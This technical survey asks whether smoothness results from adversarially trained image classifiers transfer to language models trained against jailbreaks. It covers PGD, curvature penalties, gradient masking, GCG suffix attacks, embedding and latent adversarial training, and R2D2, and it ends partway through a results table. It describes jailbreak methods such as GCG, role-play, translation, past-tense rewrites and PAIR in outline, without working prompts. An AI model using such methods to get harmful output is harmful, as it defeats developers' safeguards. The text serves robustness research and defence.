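# Whether smoothness lessons from image classifiers transfer to adversarially trained language models

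## Smoothness, adversarial training and how a language model takes in text

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. Developers take ordinary training examples, search within stated limits for altered versions that make the network fail, and train it on those. The technique matured in image classification, where an attacker can make a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels by amounts too small to see. An image classifier trained this way becomes smoother, meaning that its output varies more slowly as the image changes, and researchers attribute much of its added robustness to that. Since 2024 they have applied the same kind of training to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly to stop users from extracting harmful answers. Whether the image results carry over depends on what "smoother" means and where in the language model the alteration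 takes place.

### Lipschitz constants, margins and curvature

A classifier takes an input, for an image a long list of pixel values, and gives every possible class a score. The class with the highest score is its decision, and the margin is the gap between that score and the runner-up's. Sensitivity has a standard measure too. The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

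‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

holds for every pair of inputs u and v. The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. Image researchers mostly use the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If the inequality covers all possible inputs, L is a global constant; if it covers only a neighbourhood of one input, L is local. Global constants are hard to pin down for a deep network. The cheapest estimate multiplies the constants of the separate layers, and Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, describe the result as typically loose.

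The gradient is the vector that gives the direction and rate of a function's steepest increase. For a differentiable function with a single output, the global ℓ2 Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm (the gradient's length) over all inputs. The gradient norm at one point is therefore only a lower bound on the constant, since the function may be much steeper a short distance away.

Margin and Lipschitz constant together guarantee a minimum size for any input change that alters a classifier's decision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this in general form. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the gap between their scores is 3, and that gap, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant 12. Each unit of change to the input lowers the gap by at most 12. An attacker must bring the gap down to 0 to alter the decision, so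 the change must be at least 3/12 = 0.25. With more classes, one repeats the division for every rival class and keeps the smallest answer.

If 12 is the ℓ2 constant of the whole list of scores rather than of the gap, the gap can change √2 times as fast, and the guaranteed distance drops from 0.25 to about 0.18. If 12 is a local constant that holds only within 0.1 of the input, the guarantee ends at 0.1. A small constant doesn't by itself make a network robust, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the constant and the margin by ten and leaves the guaranteed distance at 0.25. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that this worst-case guarantee can't be improved from the Lipschitz constant alone, though a particular network may well withstand larger changes.

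Curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the input moves. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measure it on the loss, the number that training tries to make small and that is large when the network is wrong. After a small change r to the input x, the loss is approximately

ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives with respect to the input. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along its principal directions. Suppose the decision flips once the loss has risen by 1, and the slope at the image is 1. With no curvature the attacker has to move a full unit. With a curvature of 4 in the same direction half a unit is enough, because 0.5 + ½ · 4 · 0.5² = 1. Two networks with identical gradients at an image can thus differ twofold in how much change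 they withstand.

In practice Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compare gradients at two points a short but finite distance apart. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and the exact second derivative is zero on each piece, so it would miss the kinks. They also warn that small gradients on their own can give a false sense of security. This can happen through gradient masking, where a defence flattens the loss right around an input, so gradient-based attacks have no gradient to follow even though inputs that fool the network still exist nearby.

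### The min-max objective

The usual mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the input, and L for the loss. The set S contains the changes the attacker may make. For images, S is normally a perturbation ball, which contains every change whose size in the chosen norm is at most some radius ε. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives 8/255 of the full range for each pixel value as a typical limit. The attack is the inner maximization, and training is the outer minimization, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under the worst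 allowed change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts at a random point in the ball. At each step, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the result is outside the ball, replaces it with the nearest image inside. After a number of steps, the training procedure updates the weights on the altered image with its original label. To check how close PGD comes to the true worst case, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and the searches ended at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues concede that PGD could still miss an isolated, higher maximum.

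The adversarial training objective is low loss throughout the ball, with no term for Lipschitz constants or curvature. Any smoothing is a side effect, so researchers have to measure it.

### From typed text to the next token

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. The language model replaces each token with its embedding, which is that token's column in an embedding matrix, so a prompt of n tokens becomes n vectors. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors, mixing information between positions. The vectors passed from one layer to the next are called latent activations. The last layer gives the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these next-token probabilities.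 An attacker tries to raise this product for a harmful answer, and a defender tries to lower it.

An attack can alter the input at the tokens, the embeddings or the activations. Altering tokens means altering the text. The best-known automated method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string to make a chosen harmful answer more probable. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a string of 20 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, and because tokens are discrete, gradients are only a rough guide to which changes will help. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts one default GCG run at 256,000 forward passes through the model and 500 backward passes. That is a lot of computation for a step that adversarial training has to repeat many times.

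Embeddings are ordinary vectors, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024), the attack adds a separate vector δᵢ to each token's embedding. Each ‖δᵢ‖ is at most ε, which is a fixed fraction of the average size of the model's token embeddings. The altered vectors need not match the embedding of any token in the vocabulary.

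When an attack perturbs activations, the lower layers process the prompt unchanged and the attack adds a vector to their output. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the lower part of the network as f and the upper part as g. Input training then uses g(f(x + δ)) and latent training uses g(f(x) + δ). They treat embeddings as the first latent state, so the two methods differ in depth. They perturb deeper layers because later layers represent concepts in a more compressed form, and a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger there. A ball of radius ε has a less obvious meaning at that depth, because neurons, unlike pixels, need not share a common scale. Casper and colleagues tried a rescaled distance and saw no clear difference in results.

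A person typing into a chat window can control only the tokens, and cannot produce every token sequence. Beyer and colleagues call a sequence admissible if the tokenizer can produce it from a string that a user submits. This excludes control tokens, which mark such things as the start of the user's turn, and sequences containing tokens that the tokenizer would have merged. For example, if the vocabulary has a single token for "then", typing those letters will not normally yield "the" followed by "n". Each admissible prompt produces one fixed sequence of embeddings, which in turn produces one set of activations in each layer. Typing cannot produce the points between those of different prompts, and Casper and colleagues note that some activation states correspond to no real input.

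An attacker needs access to a model's weights to set embeddings directly, and anyone has that access when the model is openly published. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this case and adds that such an attacker need not respect any limit ε. Users of a closed model send text through a company's interface. Most embedding and activation training therefore trains models against changes that the expected attacker cannot make. Casper and colleagues say explicitly that an attacker with access to the latent space is not the threat they have in mind. Researchers hope the protection carries over to text, but in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) said it was still unknown why it would, before proposing their own theory.

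Appending twenty tokens to a prompt also makes it longer, so no vector δ of the original shape can turn the old prompt into the new one. An ℓ2 ball of any radius around the embeddings of a request contains none of its longer rewrites. A Lipschitz constant for text therefore needs a different distance, such as the number of edits.

### Jailbreaks and attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are near-gibberish strings generated by GCG. Others are fluent, such as a role-play scenario, a translation into a less common language, or a request rewritten in the past tense. Fu and Wang distinguish token-level attacks, in which an automated search inserts or modifies tokens, from prompt-level attacks, in which a person or another language model rewrites the request.

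The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. When researchers run several attacks, they may also report an any-attack success rate, the share of requests for which at least one attack works. If two attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 requests, the any-attack rate can range from 20% to 40%, depending on how many requests both attacks succeed on.

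These numbers are less reliable than an image classifier's accuracy, because someone has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists human labels, fixed rules, trained classifiers and other language models as judges, and finds no standard definition of a valid jailbreak. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless. Small samples also add uncertainty. Beyer and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. When they ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable choices of prompt template, token filter and numerical precision. A difference of a few percentage points between defences from different papers is therefore very weak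 evidence that one is better.

A model can also bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything. Careful evaluations therefore test whether it refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), such as a question about how to stab a balloon to make it pop.

### Keeping a label and withholding harmful content

An image classifier's correct label depends on the input. A photograph of a cat should be labelled "cat", and so should every copy with slightly altered pixels. Rando and colleagues explain that the ball of radius ε stands in for visual similarity, since replacing the cat with a dog would not be an interesting attack. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) instead states the requirement for a chat model as a condition on the output: the model should not emit harmful content, whatever the prompt. The attacker can rewrite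 the whole prompt, and the requirement does not imply any particular ε.

The training objective changes accordingly. In the version that Xhonneux and colleagues use, the attack looks for the δ that makes one particular harmful answer ŷ most probable, and training then minimises

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

where y is a refusal. A further term, computed on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful. The objective makes refusal more probable around harmful prompts, and lower sensitivity is only one way to get there. In the earlier example, raising the gap from 3 to 6 and leaving the Lipschitz constant at 12 doubles the safe distance to 0.5 without any smoothing.

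Smoothness is not always desirable in text, either. Replacing "balloon" with "person" in the stabbing question changes one word but reverses the right response, whereas rewriting a request in the past tense may change many tokens and leave its meaning intact. Beyer and colleagues observe that some researchers use "robustness" to mean the stability of a model's output under limited changes to the input, while others use it to mean adherence to the developer's intentions under attack. For an image classifier, stability and correctness largely coincide within a small ball around an input. For a chat model, the link between them needs evidence on whether adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to changes in its input, and separately on whether lower sensitivity protects it against text that people can actually type.

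## What image-classifier experiments found about training and smoothness

Most of the evidence linking adversarial training to smoothness comes from experiments done on photographs between 2017 and 2021. Work since 2024 has added some important corrections. The experiments often use CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, or ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a limit. A limit such as 8/255 applies to each pixel value separately.

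### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss before and after adversarial training. They took a trained ResNet-18, a mid-sized convolutional network, and trained it on attacked CIFAR-10 images for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data). Starting from a trained network separates the effect of the attacked images from the other effects of training from scratch. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the Hessian of the loss with respect to these values has 3,072 eigenvalues, which the researchers averaged over 100 test images. In the original network, a few eigenvalues were large and the rest were small. After the extra training, the large ones were much smaller. The same happened on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

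They also proved how curvature limits the distance to a wrong answer. Suppose that the second-order approximation of the loss, with gradient g and Hessian H, is exact, and that the decision flips once the loss has risen by c. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H and u the unit vector along which the loss curves that much. The smallest change r* that fools the network, in ordinary straight-line distance, then satisfies

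(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

The lower bound uses the whole gradient, while the upper bound uses only its component along u. The bounds are equal when the gradient points exactly in the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and that direction, where 1 is perfect, was 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after. Two random directions in a space of that size would have an alignment of about 0.02.

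Suppose the gradient has length 1 and the required rise is 1. With a curvature of 40 and an alignment of 0.43, the smallest successful change is between 0.20 and 0.21. With a curvature of 0.4 and an alignment of 0.90, it is between 0.85 and 0.92. Cutting the curvature a hundredfold therefore makes the smallest successful change about four times as large. Removing the remaining curvature would add little, because the distance on a perfectly straight slope is c/‖g‖ = 1. Only a gentler slope or a larger margin would increase it further.

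Lower curvature could still be a by-product of whatever makes the network robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them attacked images. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), computes the gradient of the loss at an image, moves a short distance h along the signs of that gradient, and computes the gradient again. Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of

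‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where z is the direction of the move. If the loss is straight between the two points, the gradients match and the penalty is zero. The term constrains how the slope changes and puts no direct pressure on the loss at the second point.

After 20 epochs of training with the curvature penalty, ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 36.3% at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0.0% for ordinary training. A larger network, WideResNet-28×10, reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8% for adversarial training. Low curvature is therefore enough to produce most of the robustness of adversarial training, about 83% in the smaller network and 90% in the larger. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the adversarial training figures come from earlier work by Mądry and colleagues. The penalty may also alter other properties of the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues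 suggest that the remaining gap is due to either higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

Later researchers have also used "curvature" for other quantities. *Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) studies how sharply a network's internal representation turns as the network processes a sequence of images. In a ResNet-50, adversarial training made the path of representations straighter than the path of the input images, whereas training for robustness to shifted images straightened it only slightly. This is broadly consistent with the older finding, but a straighter path doesn't imply that the loss curves less.

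### Penalising the gradient on unaltered images

A penalty that leaves out curvature takes less compute. If the loss were linear, the worst change within a limit of ε per pixel would move every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The loss would rise by ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a three-pixel image with gradient (2, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the rise is 0.35. Adding ε‖g‖₁ to the ordinary loss approximates adversarial training to first order, without searching for an attack.

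For years this gradient-norm regularisation did poorly on large image datasets, and researchers considered it clearly inferior. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) revived it on ImageNet using Swin-B, a vision transformer, the image counterpart of the architecture behind most language models. Their attacker knows the network's weights and may change each pixel value by up to 4/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which don't use the network's gradients.

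The network trained with a penalty on the slope at unaltered images reached a robust accuracy of 51.58%, about 92% of the 56.12% reached by a strong adversarially trained network that used three PGD steps per image. The gap shrank to 1.18 percentage points at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 0.42 at 1/255. It widened at larger limits but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255. A training batch took 1.85 seconds for the penalised network, compared with 2.94 for adversarial training and 0.75 for ordinary training.

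Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced much of the gradient penalty's earlier failure to the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that a network applies between layers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so it has a kink at zero. The kink makes the network's gradient jump from one flat piece to the next, and a training method that must differentiate the gradient itself then works poorly. GeLU is a rounded version without the kink. The researchers trained copies of a ResNet-50 with each activation, using the same recipe. Under the gradient penalty, the ReLU copy ended at 6.8% robust accuracy and the GeLU copy at 30.0%. Under adversarial training the choice hardly mattered, with 31.6% for ReLU and 32.6% for GeLU. The failure of a smoothness penalty is therefore weak evidence against smoothness, since the optimisation may have failed first.

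Two existing networks also differed in slope. The average ‖g‖₁ was 3,892 for a publicly available ordinary Swin-B and 37 for an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, it averaged 11 on images where a ten-step attack failed and 76 on images where the attack succeeded.

Robust networks tend to have gradients that concentrate on the edges of objects, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B to align its gradients with image edges, without penalizing their size. It reached a robust accuracy of 35.0%, about three fifths of the adversarially trained model's. Robustness evidently depends on which features a network responds to as well as how strongly it responds.

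### One-step attacks as a sign of smoothness

If the loss is nearly straight, an attacker gains little from taking many small steps, because one full-length step along the initial gradient ends in about the same place. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues saw this in their ResNet-18. They compared 20 steps of PGD with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the full limit ε in one step. At ε = 4/255, the original network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the one-step attack and 0.2% under PGD. After adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%, so the one-step attack was nearly as effective as PGD.

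A small gap between one-step and many-step attacks is a quick but potentially misleading test of smoothness, and training only on one-step attacks saves computation but can fail. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed how. This training rewards a network for having low loss at the point where the one-step attack lands. The network can achieve this by becoming robust, or by developing sharp local curvature around each training image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum, because the network satisfies the training objective while the harmful inputs still exist.

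Researchers tested an Inception v3 network that an earlier team had trained on ImageNet with one-step attacks of up to 16/256. The network resisted the one-step attack but not a version that began with a random step. Its error rate was 22.0% on unaltered images and 26.6% under the one-step attack, compared with 69.6% under that attack for an ordinary Inception v3. The researchers then used half of the allowed change for a random step and the other half for a gradient step from the new position, which raised the error rate to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random one reached only 58.3%, so for this network a random first step worked better than following the gradient at the original image. Images that the researchers had altered to fool other networks, without using this network's gradients, produced error rates of 35% to 36%.

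The average gradient norm was 0.17 in the trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one, so none of this came from a flat loss. Gradient masking can occur where the loss is steep and crooked as well as where it is flat, and one could not tell from the gradient norm alone which kind of network one has.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues trained the network partly on attacks computed on other, fixed networks, whose gradients it can't distort. For Inception v3, this lowered the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the network still failed against many-step attacks that used its own weights. They also added the random step during training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The resulting network classified over 90% of images correctly under the attack used in training, but 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD.

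One-step training can still work, however. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) cited robust networks that other teams had trained on deliberately weak attacks, but said nobody had explained why these networks withstood stronger ones. The practical safeguard is to attack a finished network in several independent ways, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with the WideResNet they trained with the curvature penalty. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%, and its accuracy was 44.5% under an attack that uses no gradients, so they found no sign of masking. Such checks matter at least as much for language models, where attacks take enough computation to make shortcuts tempting.

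### Flatness in input space and in weight space

The loss depends on both the image and the network's weights, and it can be flat with respect to either. Input-space flatness means the loss hardly changes when the image changes slightly, which is relevant to attacks because an attacker alters the image. Weight-space flatness means the loss hardly changes when the weights change slightly. It became popular because many studies had linked it to good performance on new, unattacked data.

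For a single linear layer, smoothness in the weights and smoothness in the input are equivalent. If a network multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2, raising the input to 3.3 has the same effect as raising the weight to 2.2. This equivalence doesn't hold for deep networks. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two ResNets with the same architecture and about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 0.0% for the network with ordinary training and 44.71% for the one with adversarial training. Both networks' losses formed similar wide, flat valleys when plotted against changes in the weights. When plotted against changes in the image, the ordinary network's loss had a narrow, sharp pit around each input, while the robust network's had a broad basin. These plots are two-dimensional slices through spaces with thousands or millions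 of dimensions, so they illustrate the difference better than they measure it.

Adversarial training may sharpen the loss in weight space, although its purpose is to make the network respond less to changes in the input. Liu and colleagues trained networks with different limits ε on the perturbation size and computed the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights. The eigenvalues rose consistently with ε, because the worst-case image depends on the weights and can jump when they change. They illustrate this with a toy network that has one input, x = 1, one weight θ, and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). The worst input is 1 + ε when θ is positive and 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 at θ = 0. With ε = 0.6 the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and with ε = 1.2 it jumps from −0.1 to 1.1. A larger ε therefore makes a sharper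 kink in the loss.

Among networks that have all had adversarial training, flatness in weight space predicts performance on attacked test images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They measured how much the robust loss, meaning the loss on attacked images, rose when they added random noise to the weights. Networks with a flatter robust loss had a lower robust loss on test images, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation was 0.54 when the researchers searched for the most damaging weight change instead of using a random one. They warn that flatness of the ordinary loss shouldn't track robustness, which fits the plots by Yu and colleagues.

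Results from Stutz and colleagues also cast some doubt on eigenvalues as a measure of smoothness. When they rescaled one network's weights without changing its robustness, its largest eigenvalue went from 1,990 to either 505 or 7,936, depending on the direction of the scaling. Across their networks, the largest eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness. Their own measure avoids the scaling problem by setting the size of the noise relative to the size of each layer's weights.

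Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what connects the two kinds of flatness. They split a network into a feature extractor φ, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer of weights w, which turns those numbers into class probabilities ŷ. For that last layer they derive a measure of sharpness:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖²

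The middle factor depends only on confidence. With two classes at 50% each it is 0.5, and at 99% and 1% it is about 0.02, whichever class is right. For a network at a minimum of its training loss, they then bound how much the loss can rise when the image moves by at most δ:

rise in loss ≤ (δ²/2r²) · L²κ + (δ³/24r³) · kmL⁶

Here L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, r is a lower limit on ‖φ(x)‖, and k and m are the dimensions of the last layer. A flat last layer shrinks only the first term. The second term doesn't depend on κ, so even perfect flatness guarantees robustness only within a limited distance, and a large L makes both terms grow quickly. Flatness in the weights therefore protects against changed images only to the extent that the features vary smoothly with the image. Walter and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight.

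Their experiment on a ResNet-18 shows this limitation. They multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 without retraining. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes no decision, but a larger factor makes the network more confident and its loss flatter. At a factor of 0.5, the loss along a weak attack rose from the first step. At 50, it stayed almost constant at first and then rose sharply. The larger factor had widened the flat region around the image without making any image harder to misclassify.

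Walter and colleagues also followed a stronger attack, with a limit of 8/255, step by step. Sharpness peaked as the image crossed into the wrong class, then fell to almost zero while the loss stayed high. The attack had ended in a wide, flat region where the network was confident but wrong, which they call the Uncanny Valley. Anyone who measures flatness only at the end of an attack may therefore mistake a successful attack for a stable, correct answer.

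Part of their argument does not carry over to language models as it stands. They show that in networks built from ReLU, convolutional and similar layers, all curvature in earlier layers comes from the last layer, which justifies studying that layer alone. They exclude transformers in a footnote because attention, which mixes information between positions, can add its own curvature.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses a related connection between weight curvature and input curvature to lower input curvature indirectly, through ordinary training dynamics. In its experiments, explicit curvature penalties made training about four times slower. The method is meant to stabilise attributions (estimates of how much each pixel contributed to a decision), so the paper leaves open how much the method could improve robust accuracy.

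### The cost in accuracy and data

Robust networks make more mistakes on ordinary images. The table gives clean accuracy under three kinds of training. The first three rows come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and the last comes from Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues.

| Network and images | Ordinary training | Smoothness penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 81.2% (curvature) | 79.4% |
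| WideResNet-28×10, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% | 83.1% (curvature) | 87.3% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 96.3% | 91.1% (curvature) | 93% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.2% | 77.8% (gradient norm) | 77.2% |

Gradient penalties reduce clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training does, so the loss isn't specific to training on attacked images. The size of the loss also depends on the penalty's weight. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised the weight from 1.2 to 1.4, robust accuracy rose by about 1 point and clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points.

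If the limit ε is too large, adversarial training can produce a classifier that gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, such a constant output minimizes the adversarial loss once ε is large enough. In deep networks, they saw training with large ε stall near the starting point and sometimes end in a constant classifier, especially when the network was small. A constant classifier is perfectly smooth but useless, much like a chat model that refuses every request. Raising ε gradually from a small value helped. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG network, an older convolutional design, a linear warm-up cut clean error from 28.3% to 23.6% and slightly reduced robust error.

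Robustness also generalises poorly from the training images to new ones. Stutz and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs with standard adversarial training at 8/255. By the end, it misclassified 10.7% of attacked training images and 62.8% of attacked test images. Robustness on the test images had begun to decline shortly after epoch 60 while robustness on the training images kept improving, a pattern called robust overfitting. Stopping early reduced the error on attacked test images to 54.6%. Adding unlabelled images reduced it to 48.9%, the lowest of any variant they tried, and cut the gap between training and test images to 5.7 points.

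Those numbers measure robustness on new photographs under the same kind of attack. If a defence's robustness doesn't carry over from one set of photographs to another, there is little reason to expect it to protect against a different kind of attack. For language models, both the requests and the attacks change.

### Lessons to test on language models

1. Adversarial training makes the loss less steep and less curved around inputs.
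2. Penalising curvature or gradient size directly, without attacked examples, gives most of the robustness of adversarial training, provided that the optimisation works.
3. On a smoothed network a one-step attack does nearly as well as a many-step attack. The same pattern after one-step training may be gradient masking, so it counts as evidence only if random starts, transferred attacks and gradient-free attacks agree.
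4. Flatness in the weights and flatness in the input are separate properties. Among adversarially trained networks, a robust loss that is flat in the weights goes with better robustness on new data, but flatness can also reflect mere confidence, including confidence in a wrong answer.
5. Robustness lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, requires more varied training data, and can collapse into a constant output when the perturbation ball is too large.

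## Experiments that train language models against token and embedding perturbations

### Smoothness penalties in BERT-type models

In 2019, researchers applied adversarial training on token embeddings to BERT and RoBERTa, language models with 110 to 356 million parameters that read a text and assign it to a class. They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than to defend against attacks. They tested the models on GLUE, a set of nine language tasks. In one of these, RTE, the model must determine whether one sentence follows from another.

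Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added an explicit smoothness penalty to the ordinary loss. For a training text with embeddings x, the penalty is

max over ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) ]

where f(x) is the list of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If a perturbation moves the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the bracket comes to about 0.08. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so any change in the output adds to the penalty, even around a text that the model misclassifies. Jiang and colleagues describe the penalty as a measure of local Lipschitz continuity, which makes it the closest text counterpart to the gradient and curvature penalties on image classifiers. They approximated the maximum with a single gradient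 step in an ℓ∞ ball of radius 10⁻⁵.

SMART combines a smoothness penalty with a second component that keeps each round of weight updates from changing the model's outputs too much. It improved accuracy on all eight tasks tested. BERT went from 84.5% to 85.6% on MNLI, which has 393,000 training examples, and from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, which has 2,500. With the smoothness penalty removed, accuracy fell back to 84.8% on MNLI, so the penalty produced most of the gain there. On RTE it fell only to 70.8%, so the second component alone produced nearly all of the gain.

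Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, stayed closer to the method used for image classifiers by training the model to predict the correct label from perturbed embeddings. Each PGD step requires a backward pass, which can also yield gradients for the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps, then updates the weights once. The overall GLUE score rose from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT and from 88.5 to 88.8 for RoBERTa. Zhu and colleagues contrast this with computer vision, where adversarial training had lowered accuracy by as much as 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet.

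They also checked whether perturbing embeddings during training had flattened the loss, and in most cases it had. They ran 2,000 steps of PGD around each held-out text and recorded the largest rise in loss. Compared with ordinary training, FreeLB lowered the median rise from 0.00051 to 0.00030 on RTE, and from 0.00061 to 0.00014 on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical. Standard PGD training lowered the median slightly on RTE but raised it to 0.0128 on CoLA, about twenty times the value for ordinary training.

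The opposite effects on accuracy partly reflect how researchers chose the perturbation radius. Image researchers pick ε to match a threat and accept the loss of accuracy, whereas these teams could pick whichever radius improved accuracy. Their gains were also largest on small datasets, where a big model easily overfits and almost any regularization helps. The image lesson about flatter losses holds for these classifiers in embedding space, but the results don't show what happens at radii large enough to matter to an attacker.

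### Training on text found by an attack

Research on chat models returned to defending against attackers. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful requests for comparing attacks and defences, along with Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a method that trains on text found by the GCG attack. An earlier team had reported negative results with simpler adversarial training.

A single GCG attack on a model with 7 billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 data-centre graphics processor (GPU), so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked requests and gradually improves the attacks during training. At each update, it draws 8 requests from the pool and runs five GCG steps on each against the current model. It then adds three losses. The "away" loss, −log(1 − p), shrinks as the probability p of the harmful answer falls. The "toward" loss shrinks as a fixed refusal becomes more probable.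 The third is the ordinary training loss on everyday conversations. Every 50 updates, R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

Training Mistral-7B this way for 500 updates took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Attacking 8 requests from scratch at every update would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the trained model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Robustness improved less against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target complies.

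Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeated R2D2 training on Mistral-7B and tested the model at several points during training. They measured GCG's success in two ways, by replaying a fixed set of strings made in advance and by running the attack afresh on each version of the model. They also counted how often the model refused harmless requests that sound dangerous and how often it gave clearly helpful answers to 60 ordinary prompts.

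| Updates | GCG, replayed | GCG, run afresh | Harmless requests refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

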